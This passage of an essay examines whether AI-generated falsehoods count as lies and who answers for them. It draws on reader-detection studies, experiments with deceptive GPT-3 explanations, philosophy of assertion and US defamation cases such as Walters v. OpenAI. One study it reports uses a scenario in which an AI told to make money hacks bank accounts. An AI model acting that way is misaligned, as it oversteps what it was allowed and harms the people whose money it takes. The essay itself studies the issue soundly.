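Readers' ability to recognise generated text varies with the test. Fronteras Desk's *People can't tell AI-generated profiles from human ones* describes an early study in which 4,600 people judged job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb host profiles. They did about as well as chance, but they often agreed with each other. They seem to have shared the mistaken belief that human authors were more likely to write in the first person, describe past events or mention family.

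In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), 286 people did much better. They read ten pairs of passages about moral questions, and most of them picked out the generated passage in nine of the ten pairs. They knew that each pair contained one human and one generated passage and could compare the two, which people reading a single forum post cannot do.

In *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 154 participants made 918 judgements of news fragments, separately rating how likely each was to be machine-generated and how legitimate it seemed. On average, neither rating differed significantly between human-written and machine-generated fragments.

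Participants in a study by Loth and colleagues judged fragments from GPT-4 to be more human than those from any other model. On a scale where higher numbers mean more machine-like, GPT-4 scored 0.20 and the others scored between 0.44 and 0.58. Loth and colleagues conclude that detection becomes less reliable as models become more capable, but GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4, scored 0.47, which does not fit that pattern. They also think participants got better at spotting generated text during a session, because their ratings fell at first. But falling ratings mean that people were calling more of the text human, which is not by itself an improvement.

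All the models named in this study date from 2024 or earlier, so its results don't show how well people recognise the output of current ones. The study is still useful because it separates who readers think wrote a text from whether they believe it. A reader may correctly think that a program wrote the sentence about the clinic and still believe it, or may doubt it even while thinking that a neighbour wrote it.

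### How false explanations change beliefs

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on the effect of false explanations. The main results come from 589 people who each rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, an AI system labelled the headline true or false, and participants could revise their rating. Some saw only this verdict, while others also saw an explanation. Everyone received both correct and incorrect verdicts.

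The researchers generated the explanations by having GPT-3 complete the sentences "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because" for each headline. They called an explanation honest if it supported the right verdict and deceptive if it supported the wrong one. The table gives the estimated effects on belief, in points on the five-point scale.

| | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
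| Incorrect verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of a deceptive explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The incorrect verdicts accounted for most of the effect in misleading readers, and the explanations added to it. Some explanations were logically invalid, meaning they would not have established the verdict even if true. For false headlines, belief was 0.35 points lower with invalid explanations than with valid ones. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly less likely to be misled. People who said they knew more about the topic were slightly more likely to believe false headlines after a deceptive explanation.

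Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not preregistered this comparison, and the difference may partly reflect the rating scale. Someone who has rated a true headline 4 can move only one point towards the truth but three points towards falsehood. If people's initial ratings are mostly right, deceptive explanations have more room to change them. The researchers suggest instead that deceptive explanations, like false news, may be more novel and emotional.

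The experiment shows that generated falsehoods can persuade people, but it did not test whether intent makes them more persuasive. In both conditions, GPT-3's task was to complete a sentence. It was the researchers who intended to produce misleading explanations, and they told participants about the deception afterwards. Readers who knew nothing about the author would have had no reason to react differently if the same words had come from someone who believed them.

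Intent can still affect persuasion indirectly, because someone who wants to deceive can choose the best of several attempts. The researchers generated ten explanations for each headline and ranked them by relevance and lack of repetition before checking their accuracy and logic. The rival could similarly choose the best of twenty drafts about the clinic, while the neighbour who misread the notice would probably post the first one.

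### Whether people say that a robot lied

Readers may judge a falsehood differently once they know about the author. In Kneer's *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021), 333 people read a story about Ken, a receptionist at a London hotel. In some versions Ken is an experienced employee, and in others he is an advanced robot that can make its own decisions. A guest asks to speak to the manager. Ken thinks she is in her office and does not want visitors, so he answers that she is not in the hotel.

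When the manager was in her office, 92% of participants said that Ken had lied, whether Ken was a human or a robot. In another version, she had gone out without Ken knowing, so the answer was accidentally true. In that case, 75% said the human had lied and 64% said the robot had, a difference that was not statistically significant. In every version, roughly three-quarters or more said that Ken intended to deceive the guest, though when the answer was accidentally true, they said this more often of the human. Participants blamed the robot about as much as they blamed the human.

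When Ken's answer was false, about 10 percentage points more people said he had lied than said he had intended to deceive. This fits the view of Carson and Sorensen that lying does not require an intent to deceive. Kneer mentions another possibility, that some participants thought Ken did not care whether the guest was deceived.

The story stated what Ken thought, so participants did not have to decide whether a robot can think anything. A similar story about the clinic would have to say that the chatbot thought the licence was valid, but people dispute whether real models have such beliefs. The experiment shows how people judge a robot whose belief contradicts its words, but not whether any existing system is like that.

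People's blame seems to depend more on what an agent knows than on what kind of agent it is. In an experiment reported in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021), the type of agent had no significant effect on whether people said it knew something. The type of agent did affect blame, but it accounted for only 4% of the variation left over by the other factors, compared with about 22% for the agent's knowledge.

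### Whom people hold responsible

Kneer asked participants how much blame Ken deserved, but did not ask about the company that built the robot. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 220 people in the United Kingdom and the United States who had received deceptive answers from ChatGPT, and asked them who was responsible. About 50% chose ChatGPT's designers or creators, 21% chose ChatGPT itself and 10% chose its users.

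The survey used "deceptive" very broadly. The most common types of deception participants reported were oversimplified answers (54% of participants) and outdated ones (42%), though few people would call an outdated answer a lie. Zhan and colleagues deliberately use a notion of deception that requires no intention on the machine's part, so the results mostly concern responsibility for errors. In follow-up interviews with 12 participants, three suggested that ChatGPT tries to assemble answers that sound right whether or not they are, which is close to the charge of bullshit.

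An experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) used a case more like that of a rival who asks a chatbot only for more bookings. A user tells an AI system to make money, and the system does so by hacking into bank accounts. The 50 participants blamed the AI more than the user and thought it had contributed more to the harm. They also rated the AI as better able to foresee the outcome (67.9, compared with 38.1 for the user). The story included no developer to blame, but these judgments seem reasonable as a comparison of the AI and the user, since the AI chose the method and the user had requested nothing harmful.

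These results are compatible, because each study asked people about different candidates for blame. A person can blame a robot when asked only about the robot, blame an AI system more than an innocent user, and still hold the designers mainly responsible when they are one of the options. *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (Brewer Gillham, 2024) describes a study, *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, in which people considered three deceptive robots. Participants found it acceptable for a robot to lie about the world to spare someone pain, but not to lie about its own abilities. They usually blamed the unacceptable deceptions on third parties such as the developers. They were asked directly whether anyone else in the scenario had behaved deceptively, which may have encouraged them to blame third parties.

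People also disagree about whether a chatbot can be responsible at all. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbots' apologies, participants emphasised in about 31% of their explanations that people create and control AI. Others held that a machine without consciousness or emotions cannot be morally accountable, which is close to the conclusion of the five-step argument.

### What these judgements can settle

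Ordinary judgements are good evidence about the ordinary concept of lying. If "lie" applied only to humans, most of Kneer's participants should have refused to apply it to the robot. The meaning of the word alone therefore does not rule out lying by machines, and someone who thinks machines cannot lie needs an argument about what they lack.

The same judgements are poor evidence about what goes on inside a machine. Nearly everyone who watches *Othello* would agree that Iago lies and intends to deceive, but Iago is a fictional character and has no mind. The audience accepts the beliefs and motives he has in the play, just as Kneer's participants accepted the story's description of Ken.

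People's judgements of a machine can also change while the machine stays the same. In an experiment reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people who had watched a short video presenting language models as companions attributed more mental capacities to them than people whose video presented them as machines. According to *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024), the same person may spontaneously describe a robot in mental terms and, after careful thought, deny that it has a mind. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, note that the public's views about models' mental states often differ from those of experts. Experts can also be wrong, but they at least have access to experiments on the models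 themselves.

Kneer replies that people's everyday ideas about minds, rather than technical theories, determine how they treat robots. This plausibly predicts whom people will blame, but it does not show that they are right to blame them. Kneer also worries that blaming a machine may lead people to excuse the humans who use it, and reports that his experiments with Stuart found this effect. A rival who had a chatbot write the story about the clinic could then benefit both when readers believed the story and when they later blamed the chatbot for it.

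## Assertion, commitment and who answers for the words

Premise 3 of the five-step argument is that a sense of certainty and a choice about misleading make an author accountable. The neighbour who misread the licence notice did not choose to mislead anyone, yet the clinic can fairly demand a correction, so something else must also be able to make an author accountable. Many philosophers have looked for it in assertion, the act of putting a claim forward as true.

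### What a speaker takes on

People can utter a sentence without asserting it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street". The speaker has not asserted that it is raining, and may not know whether it is. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce likewise distinguished a proposition from what a person does with it. Philosophers disagree about what a speaker must do with a proposition to assert it.

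On the sincerity account, an assertion expresses the speaker's belief. The philosopher Bernard Williams tied assertion to "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe". The account would explain Moore's paradox, the puzzle of why "It's raining, but I don't believe it" sounds absurd even though both halves could be true. Language models seem to have learned to treat assertion the same way. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) examined what models expect a speaker called Robin to be able to say in various situations. Their expectations probably fit a rule that Robin may assert only what she believes. Teasing and reading aloud don't count as asserting. One of the alternatives was a rule that she may assert only what her evidence justifies.

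Peirce held that to assert a proposition is to take responsibility for its truth. In *The definition of assertion*, Marsili calls this idea of commitment influential. In Robert Brandom's version, a speaker who asserts something must give reasons for it if challenged and withdraw it if the reasons fail, while hearers gain the right to repeat it and refer any challenge back to the speaker. *Commitment and Obligation in Speech Act Theory* argues that we should instead understand the commitment as an obligation to ensure that the claim is true. On Brandom's version, a neighbour who shows people the notice, sees the mistake and withdraws the post has done what the assertion required. If the obligation was to ensure the truth, the neighbour had already failed when the post went up.

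A third account concerns trust. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Richard Moran argues that a speaker who tells us something gives us a reason to believe it that differs from ordinary evidence, because the speaker freely assumes responsibility for its truth. A review of *The Exchange of Words* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives an example. If you see someone go to the fridge, you have evidence that there is beer in it. If they tell you there is, they also give you their assurance. The reviewer objects that an assurance is itself a distinctive kind of evidence. That may be right, but if there is no beer, only someone who told you there was owes you an explanation. Edward Hinchman's *Telling as Inviting to Trust* similarly argues that a speaker who tells you something takes on part of your responsibility for what you believe.

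The assurance account explains why two people can post identical words and owe their readers different things. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an internet forum post, argues that our reaction to a text should depend on how it was produced, and that someone who asserts a claim in public should stake some reputation on it.

### What the neighbour owes, and what intent adds

The three accounts give different verdicts on the people who posted that the clinic had lost its licence.

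| Account | Rival, who knows it is false | Neighbour, who misread the notice | User who reposts it without a view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | Breaks the rule | Keeps the rule | Breaks the rule, if reposting is asserting |
| Commitment | Must defend or withdraw the claim | Must defend or withdraw the claim | The same, unless the repost only reports what others say |
| Assurance | Invites trust in order to abuse it | Invites trust and lets readers down by mistake | Depends on whether readers take the repost as the user's own word |

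People complain about honest mistakes like the neighbour's, so readers can demand more than sincerity. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, gives the example of telling a friend that the sun is shining when it isn't. The speaker owes the friend an apology or an excuse. An excuse such as "I misread the notice" makes sense only if the speaker had something to answer for, so the strong reading of premise 3, that nobody is accountable without a choice to mislead, is false.

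Löhr adds that a speaker owes these things to particular people. If you tell me that the bank is open on Sundays, I can demand an explanation, but a stranger normally cannot. On this account, the neighbour owes them to the people who read the post, but not to the clinic, which was its subject and not its audience. The clinic's complaint is that the post harmed its business, and it would have the same complaint if the neighbour had damaged its sign. So the neighbour has at least two things to answer for, and neither depends on what the neighbour wanted.

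Intent changes how much blame an author deserves and what they deserve it for. The neighbour's excuse leaves them to blame only for careless reading, and a prompt correction may settle the matter. The rival has no such excuse, and would be lying again by offering one. A correction would not settle the rival's case, because the rival also used the readers' trust against them. Readers may reasonably double-check the neighbour's next post about a notice, and ignore anything the rival posts about the clinic.

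The weaker version of premise 3 requires only that an author be capable of doubt and of choosing to mislead. The neighbour was capable of both, so the example does not refute it. Much of the debate about models concerns which abilities a speaker needs to assert anything.

### Functions and sanctions

Butlin and Viebahn's *AI assertion* (2025) sets two requirements for making assertions. An asserter's outputs must have a descriptive function, which is roughly the function of describing how things are. The agents it interacts with must also be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice governed by norms. A model with only its initial training fails the first requirement, because the function of its outputs is at most to be probable. A model further trained to be correct, or to stick to its sources, may meet the first requirement, but Butlin and Viebahn think it still fails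 the second.

Williams and Bayne (2024) argue in *Chatting with Bots* that an asserter can be sanctioned only if other people track its credibility, it is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for it. We can track how often a chatbot is right, and training on people's ratings may make it sensitive to their judgements. But nothing is bad for a system without interests, and a chatbot would probably need to be conscious or care about something to have interests.

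Butlin and Viebahn describe a thermometer with a button that people press when the reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It has a credibility record and responds to it, but it seems absurd to say that the thermometer asserts anything or that pressing the button punishes it.

The thermometer may seem incapable of assertion for other reasons, though. Williams and Bayne point out that it cannot defend or explain a reading and doesn't switch between stating, asking and pretending. If it had these abilities, along with something like beliefs, it would be less obvious that it asserts nothing.

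The requirement that losing credibility be bad for the speaker also looks too strong when applied to single claims. Suppose the neighbour posts the story about the clinic under a false name, a day before moving abroad for good. The neighbour won't suffer for being wrong, but the post is still an assertion and its readers still deserve a correction. Butlin and Viebahn can fairly reply that people are the kind of speaker that others can sanction, even if this person has escaped. But that makes their requirement a condition on who can take part in the practice of assertion. It does not show that speakers are answerable for a false claim only when somebody can make them suffer for it.

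### Cooperation and respect

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, also thinks that models lack something assertion requires, but for him it is an attitude of the speaker to the hearer. People normally cooperate when they pass on knowledge by asserting it. A cooperative speaker considers the hearer's goal in the conversation and acts accordingly, for example by giving a relevant and true answer to a question. Almotahari calls this disposition discursive respect.

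He argues that models lack it because we would owe it to them in return. If two people share a project and one shows the other this kind of respect, the other benefits and ought to return it. Someone who doesn't is "mooching". But we do not owe chatbots this respect, so they cannot be showing it to us and are not cooperative speakers. Since an asserter must be able to pass on knowledge in the cooperative way, he concludes that present-day models cannot assert.

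Some defenders of chatbots would reply that the attitudes behind a sentence don't matter to the person who learns from it. Travellers learn the same thing from an airport announcement whether an employee or a computer produced it, so we could call the computer's version a "quasi-assertion" and lose nothing important. Almotahari answers that if quasi-assertion depends on cooperation, models can't do it, and if it doesn't, it passes on knowledge in a different way from human assertion.

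The argument's weak point is the claim that we owe chatbots nothing. Almotahari defines respect as a disposition to weigh something appropriately in deliberation and act on it. A chatbot that works out what its user needs and adjusts its answer seems to have much of this disposition. If the disposition is enough for respect, either users owe chatbots something or respect does not always have to be returned. If it is not enough, because respect also requires caring about the other person, the argument rests on the claim that models don't care, which is what its opponents wanted him to establish.

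The conclusion also has limited bearing on accountability. Almotahari uses "assertion" for a particular way of transmitting knowledge, and accepts that others may use the word more broadly. Even if a model's sentence about the clinic is not an assertion in his sense, somebody may still have to answer for it.

### Speaking on behalf of someone else

If a model cannot assert, perhaps a person or company asserts something through it. Philip Nickel proposed this in 2013. In his example, which Williams and Bayne retell, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour. The daughter speaks to the shopkeeper, but the request is the father's and he is responsible for it. Nickel holds that ultimate responsibility for artificial speech likewise lies with persons or companies, "or with nobody at all", and that it would be absurd to hold a computer to a promise.

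In proxy assertion, one party asserts something through another, as a company does through a spokesperson. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel developed the idea in 2022. They imagine a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. The department implicitly endorses whatever the system produces, so a notice from the system is the department's notice.

Williams and Bayne object that most conversations with a general chatbot have no principal whose assertion the chatbot conveys. The police department's blanket endorsement is unusual. The father wanted flour, but nobody at the company that runs the chatbot had a view about the clinic's licence, and no person saw the sentence before the user did.

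They also use an argument from Butlin and Viebahn. Some proxies read out a script and only relay another person's words. Others, like a spokesperson answering unexpected questions, are free to interpret what the principal thinks, and make their own assertions about the principal's views. A chatbot does far more than read out a script, but if it resembles the spokesperson, it needs the abilities that the proxy account was meant not to require.

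These are good objections to the claim that a company asserted the sentence about the clinic, but they do not show that the company has nothing to answer for. A newspaper can be answerable for a reader's letter it prints, even though the editor has no opinion on the subject. A company that invites the public to ask its chatbot questions also gives people a reason to rely on the answers. The invitation is the company's own act, whoever or whatever composed the answers, so the assurance account can apply to it even if not every sentence has a principal.

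Companies also try to limit their commitments. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded to a lawsuit by arguing that it offers ChatGPT "as is" and doesn't promise accuracy. People can weaken a commitment in the same way by saying "I may be wrong, but I think the clinic lost its licence", but they can't cancel it altogether. Someone who adds "I may be wrong" to every sentence and still wants people to act on what they say should expect complaints.

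Someone choosing a doctor might download a model and run it on a laptop. Only the user then operates the model, and its developer may never learn what it produced. If the user asks about the clinic and gets the false answer that it has lost its licence, Nickel's "nobody at all" may be the right description. But if the user then tells a friend that the clinic has lost its licence, the user has asserted it.

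### Partial assertion

Williams and Bayne think the case that chatbots make assertions is too strong to dismiss. People keep using chatbots partly because their outputs are informative often enough. Chatbots also seem to use sentences for different purposes. We worry about a false statement in a chatbot's answer but not in a short story it writes, which suggests that we treat only the answer as presenting something as fact. And chatbots will often defend a claim, explain it, and withdraw it when someone shows that it is unsupported, as the commitment account requires of speakers.

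Williams and Bayne propose that assertion comes in degrees. When a toddler answers "What did you do today?" with "zoo!", it is hard to say whether the child has asserted anything. The child may have a confused idea of what a zoo is, a limited grasp of what the listener knows and no concern for being thought truthful. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion, and compare it to a child's first unsteady steps, which are neither walking nor a failure to walk. They think that current chatbots are also proto-asserters, though with different strengths from a toddler's.

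This allows them to accept part of each objection to chatbot assertion. Perhaps models cannot fully understand "red" without seeing anything, but blind people understand a good deal about red from how others use the word. Models may also have states that work somewhat like intentions. Eric Todd and colleagues found internal states that represent a task, such as translating a text or finding a word's opposite. Researchers could start or interrupt the task by intervening on these states. Studies up to 2024 found that models reasoned unreliably about what other people think, but toddlers also reason unreliably about this.

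Green and Michel reject the idea of partial speech acts. They hold that promising, asserting and betting are "qualitative rather than quantitative notions", so one cannot promise to some degree. The abilities behind assertion clearly come in degrees, as children show, but it is less clear that the resulting obligations do. If a chatbot partly asserts that a clinic has lost its licence, the clinic still needs to know who should answer its complaint. When a toddler tells visitors something false, we expect a parent who hears it to correct it. If models are like toddlers in this respect, that is another reason to look for someone else to answer for what they say.

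### Make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, denies that chatbots' outputs literally mean anything. He thinks nearly every major theory of meaning implies this, because chatbots have no communicative intentions and follow no linguistic conventions. Yet people get information from them, as when someone asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and it outputs "Ouagadougou". Mallory explains this by treating conversation with a chatbot as a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who talks.

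Things can be props in such games whatever their makers intended. If an actor stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience imagines a dagger, even though the farmer didn't grow the banana for that purpose. Some games also teach us about the real world. Someone who is told that the town of Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot imagines Italy as a boot and learns where the town is. On Mallory's account, we learn from chatbots in much the same way.

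Mallory's account is unnecessary if Stone and Stojnić are right that chatbots' sentences are meaningful whether or not the chatbot performs a speech act. They point out that models are commonly trained to be honest and not to fabricate information, and that this standard makes sense only if their outputs can be true or false. If the sentence about the clinic is literally false, we can say so without pretending anything. Williams and Bayne object that, on Mallory's account, chatbots differ from calculators only in being better props. They say this ignores what goes on inside chatbots.

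Even if Mallory is right, the user can still complain, because those who supply the props for make-believe remain responsible for them. If a road map puts Crotone in the wrong place, drivers can complain to the publisher without believing that the map asserted anything. A company that offers a chatbot as a source of information is in a similar position. Make-believe would excuse the company only if users were playing for fun, which the person choosing a doctor was not doing.

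### Holding the chatbot to its words

Löhr thinks all of these approaches leave something out. A responsibility gap arises when we would normally hold someone responsible for an event but nobody is an appropriate candidate. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004 with cases such as a lift that learns from traffic in an office building. An executive misses an important meeting because the lift leaves them waiting for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings in use. Critics reply that such events may simply be accidents, for which we should not expect to blame anyone.

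Löhr argues that this reply fails for chatbots, because we cannot describe what they do without words like "state", "promise" and "apologise", and these words imply that somebody is committed. He imagines a future assistant, Alexa 2.0, that keeps learning in its owner's home. If the owner orders chocolate through it and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology. But if Alexa wrongly tells the owner that the sun is shining, Löhr thinks it would be inappropriate to blame Amazon, because the company sold a device that needs time to learn and had no control over what Alexa said. The same applies if dinner is cold because Alexa failed to turn on the oven at six. The owner naturally complains to Alexa, but Alexa cannot really owe anyone anything.

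We must then either extend our notion of responsibility to cover some chatbots, or conclude that they do not speak at all and that we have no words for what they do. Löhr prefers to extend the notion.

People use words like "say" and "state" for chatbots, but this is weak evidence that chatbots take on commitments. Drivers say that the satnav told them to turn left, and nobody concludes that the satnav has obligations. We can likewise call a chatbot's sentence a statement because of its form, and leave open whether anyone is committed to it. Researchers can still describe the chatbot's behaviour in other terms.

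Löhr also assigns the company too little responsibility. Amazon could not predict the sentence about the sun, but it could predict that its assistant would sometimes be wrong, and it decided how confident the answers would sound. Löhr himself says the company becomes liable if the mistakes continue for months. He thinks speech requires a relationship directed at a particular person, and Amazon has one with the owner, who is its customer. The gap is even smaller if a company serves the same finished model to everybody, because that model did not learn its mistakes in the user's kitchen, where the company could not supervise it.

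Löhr is right that something is missing when the chatbot apologises. We expect a friend who apologises for a false statement to stop making it. A chatbot may withdraw the claim about the clinic as soon as one user objects, then give the next user the same answer unless somebody changes the model or the information it receives. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton usefully distinguishes responding to the norms of conversation from owning them. Models respond to these norms, because they adjust and repair their output when people challenge it. Owning the norms would mean treating their claims as commitments for which others can hold them accountable, which models do not do. Leighton thinks responsiveness is enough for taking part in language, but not for being responsible.

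Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, provides a little evidence on this by treating a model's opening position as a set of commitments and then challenging them. One challenge forced the model to use more morally loaded words, and another supposed a finding that contradicted one of its optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could discuss revising its position, but did not clearly take back what it had claimed. The result comes from a single system, and many people would do no better.

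Miller (2023), in *Holding Large Language Models to Account*, defends models' responsibility on different grounds. He argues that if a model can really contribute to science, it must be using language, and others can hold it responsible for its systematic errors. He concludes that it would qualify as an author of scientific papers. It is easier to accept now than in 2023 that models can contribute to science, but it is doubtful that this would qualify them as authors. A source is open to criticism if others can trace and correct its errors, but responsibility for a scientific paper also involves answering critics, sometimes years later, and correcting the published record. René van Woudenberg and colleagues argued in 2024 that ChatGPT cannot assert because it cannot take responsibility in this sense, even if its designers made truth a principle of its design.

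Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue that people who use models may get less credit than blame for the generated content. A scientist who submits a generated paper cannot take full credit for its good ideas, because the scientist did not think of them, but can deserve full blame for failing to check its references. We would expect this asymmetry on the commitment account, because credit depends on who did the work, whereas a person can commit to words that somebody or something else produced.

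### What a sanction could do to a model

The positions of Butlin and Viebahn, Löhr and Miller all depend partly on whether anyone can sanction a model. Developers can retrain or withdraw a model that produces falsehoods, and users can stop trusting it. Each of these responses has some, but not all, of the effects that a sanction has on a person.

Retraining can correct behaviour, and may do so more reliably than punishment corrects people. But it resembles recalibrating the thermometer, because we have no good reason to think that it makes anything worse for the model. It is also unclear who would be sanctioned. If retraining changes the model enough, it replaces the model that produced the sentence about the clinic with one that did not. Withdrawing the model protects future users, but it is again unclear who would be sanctioned, since there is not even a successor. A loss of trust makes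 people check the model's answers, but does not affect the model unless someone uses their complaints to change it.

None of these sanctions compensates the clinic. The neighbour could pay for lost bookings, or at least spend an afternoon telling everyone on the forum about the mistake. The model has no money, and whoever runs it provides any time it spends on corrections.

Deb Roy, who directs the MIT Center for Constructive Communication, treats this lack of exposure as the main problem with generated text. In *Words Without Consequence* (2026), an essay for The Atlantic, he asks what it means to have speech without a speaker. In a passage that MIT News quotes, he lists social sanction, legal penalty and loss of reputation as the forces that normally tie speech to consequences, all of which presuppose "a continuous agent whose future can be made worse by what they say". Roy thinks there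 is no such agent with a language model. On this view, a chatbot's "I promise" or "I'm sure" binds nobody, because it puts nothing at risk.

Roy is right that risk gives us a reason to believe people. But a speaker can have an obligation without having anything to lose, like the neighbour who posts and then moves abroad. If Roy is right, others have no way to enforce an obligation on the model, and it may also be unable to have one. Only that inability would show that its words cannot bind it.

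The more practical reply is that the people who deploy a model can lose customers, money and reputation because of what it says. Stanger and Schneier argue that we must answer for the machines we build, and they criticise companies that avoid doing so. When xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in posts in July 2025, the company blamed a code update that it described as independent of the model, and the apology appeared under Grok's name. Grok has nothing to lose by apologising, and if the public accepts the apology as settling the matter, it protects the people who do have something to lose.

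Despite this reply, a weaker form of Roy's concern still holds. A company can be harmed by the total effect of its chatbot's errors, but hardly at all by any one of them. The neighbour may run into the clinic's receptionist at the shops the next morning, whereas no employee of the chatbot's operator will, and one false sentence among millions of answers is unlikely to affect the company's income. The company therefore has a reason to reduce its overall error rate, which is valuable, but little reason to care about this clinic unless ignoring the clinic's complaint would harm the company.

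In *Q&A*, an interview with Dizikes (2026), Roy proposes that somebody should be answerable for every piece of text in public life, whether or not AI helped to write it. One problem he wants to solve is that officials can no longer easily dismiss fabricated comments on government policies, because the comments look realistic. His centre uses AI to find themes in public discussions, but lets the participants check and override the results at each important step, so that a person remains responsible for every comment.

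This works when people use a model to help them say something, because anyone who posts a generated comment can read it first and decide whether to take responsibility for it. It works less well for the person choosing a doctor, who asked the chatbot because they did not know the answer. No one had checked the sentence about the clinic before it reached them, and having a person approve every answer would make the service much slower and more expensive. Anyone who took responsibility for such answers would have to do so without having seen them, as an insurer agrees to cover accidents before they happen.

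## How courts assign fault for generated falsehoods

Defamation law lets people and businesses sue over false statements that damage their reputation. The degree of a defendant's fault depends on what they knew, what they suspected and how careful they were. The law is therefore a test of premise 3 of the five-step argument, that certainty and a choice about misleading make an author accountable. Judges have begun to apply these degrees of fault to generated text, and have either looked for fault in the company that runs the model or not required fault at all.

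### Four grades of fault

The highest grade of fault is knowledge, meaning the defendant knew the statement was false. Next comes recklessness, which in American libel law means publishing a statement despite serious doubts about its truth. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, so a person can be negligent while feeling certain that a statement is true. Under liability without fault, or strict liability, defendants are liable for a false statement however careful they were. Tennessee's definition of defamation, which Adams (2026) quotes in the Delaware court opinion *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, covers knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

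Liability without fault can extend to a publisher that did not mean to write about any real person. In the English case *Hulton v. Jones* (1910), the House of Lords upheld damages against a newspaper for a comic sketch about a churchwarden called Artemus Jones. The newspaper maintained that it had made him up, but a real barrister had the same name, and people who knew him thought the sketch was about him.

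None of the four grades requires an intent to deceive. Someone who knowingly publishes a damaging falsehood falls in the highest grade even if they expect nobody to believe it. In this respect, defamation law is closer to Carson's and Sorensen's accounts of lying than to the traditional definition.

The table shows where each source of the sentence about the clinic falls on this scale. Courts can order only people and organisations to pay damages, so the company that runs the chatbot takes the place of the model.

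| Author | Likely grade of fault | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Knowledge | Proof that the rival knew the licence was valid |
| Neighbour | Negligence, or no fault | Whether a careful person would have misread the notice |
| User who reposts | Negligence, or recklessness if they had serious doubts | Messages in which the user expressed doubt |
| Company running the chatbot | Anything from knowledge to no fault | Its safeguards, and what its staff did about complaints |

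### Actual malice

In the United States, how much fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who the plaintiff is. In 1960 the *New York Times* printed an advertisement for the civil rights movement that misstated several facts, including the number of times the police had arrested Martin Luther King. L. B. Sullivan, a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, sued and won $500,000. The Supreme Court overturned the award in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). It held that public officials can win damages for statements about their official conduct only if they prove actual malice, and it later extended the rule to other public figures.

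Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, it does not require spite. The Supreme Court wanted people to be able to criticise officials without fearing that an honest mistake would ruin them. Private plaintiffs can usually win by proving negligence, but in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Court ruled that states may not hold publishers and broadcasters liable to them without any fault.

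"Reckless disregard" is narrower than Frankfurt's indifference to truth. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Court required evidence that the defendant actually had serious doubts, so failing to check is not enough. A person who reposts the story about the clinic without wondering whether it is true is negligent at most, while someone who seriously doubts it and posts it anyway is reckless. American law thus gives the feeling of doubt some of the importance that premise 1 gives it.

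An organisation cannot feel doubt, so courts look at the people behind it. In *Sullivan*, the newspaper's files contained reports that contradicted the advertisement, and nobody had checked them. The Court held that this did not prove the *Times* knew about the errors, because the state of mind had to be "brought home" to the people responsible for publishing the advertisement.

This rule matters for the experiments on models' internal states. Suppose a probe showed that a chatbot represented the clinic's licence as valid while generating the claim that the clinic had lost it. In the philosophical debate, this would be evidence that the model had lied. An American libel court might treat the information inside the model the same way as the reports in the newspaper's files. The clinic would still have to show what somebody at the company knew.

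### Walters v. OpenAI

In the first of these cases to reach a judgment on the evidence, the plaintiff could not prove any degree of fault. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT generated a false claim that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, Riehl was on the foundation's board, found the claim suspicious, and established within 90 minutes that it was false. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia court granted the company summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial.

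The court gave three independent reasons. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as a statement of fact, because Riehl knew that ChatGPT made things up and had seen repeated warnings about it. Second, Walters had not proved fault. Third, there were no recoverable damages, because Walters admitted that he had suffered no harm.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing it would produce false statements. The court replied that this would amount to strict liability, because the company would be liable for every error no matter how much care it took. To prove negligence, Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he offered none. As a public figure, he also had to prove actual malice. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in its efforts to reduce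 false output, and Walters did not contest this.

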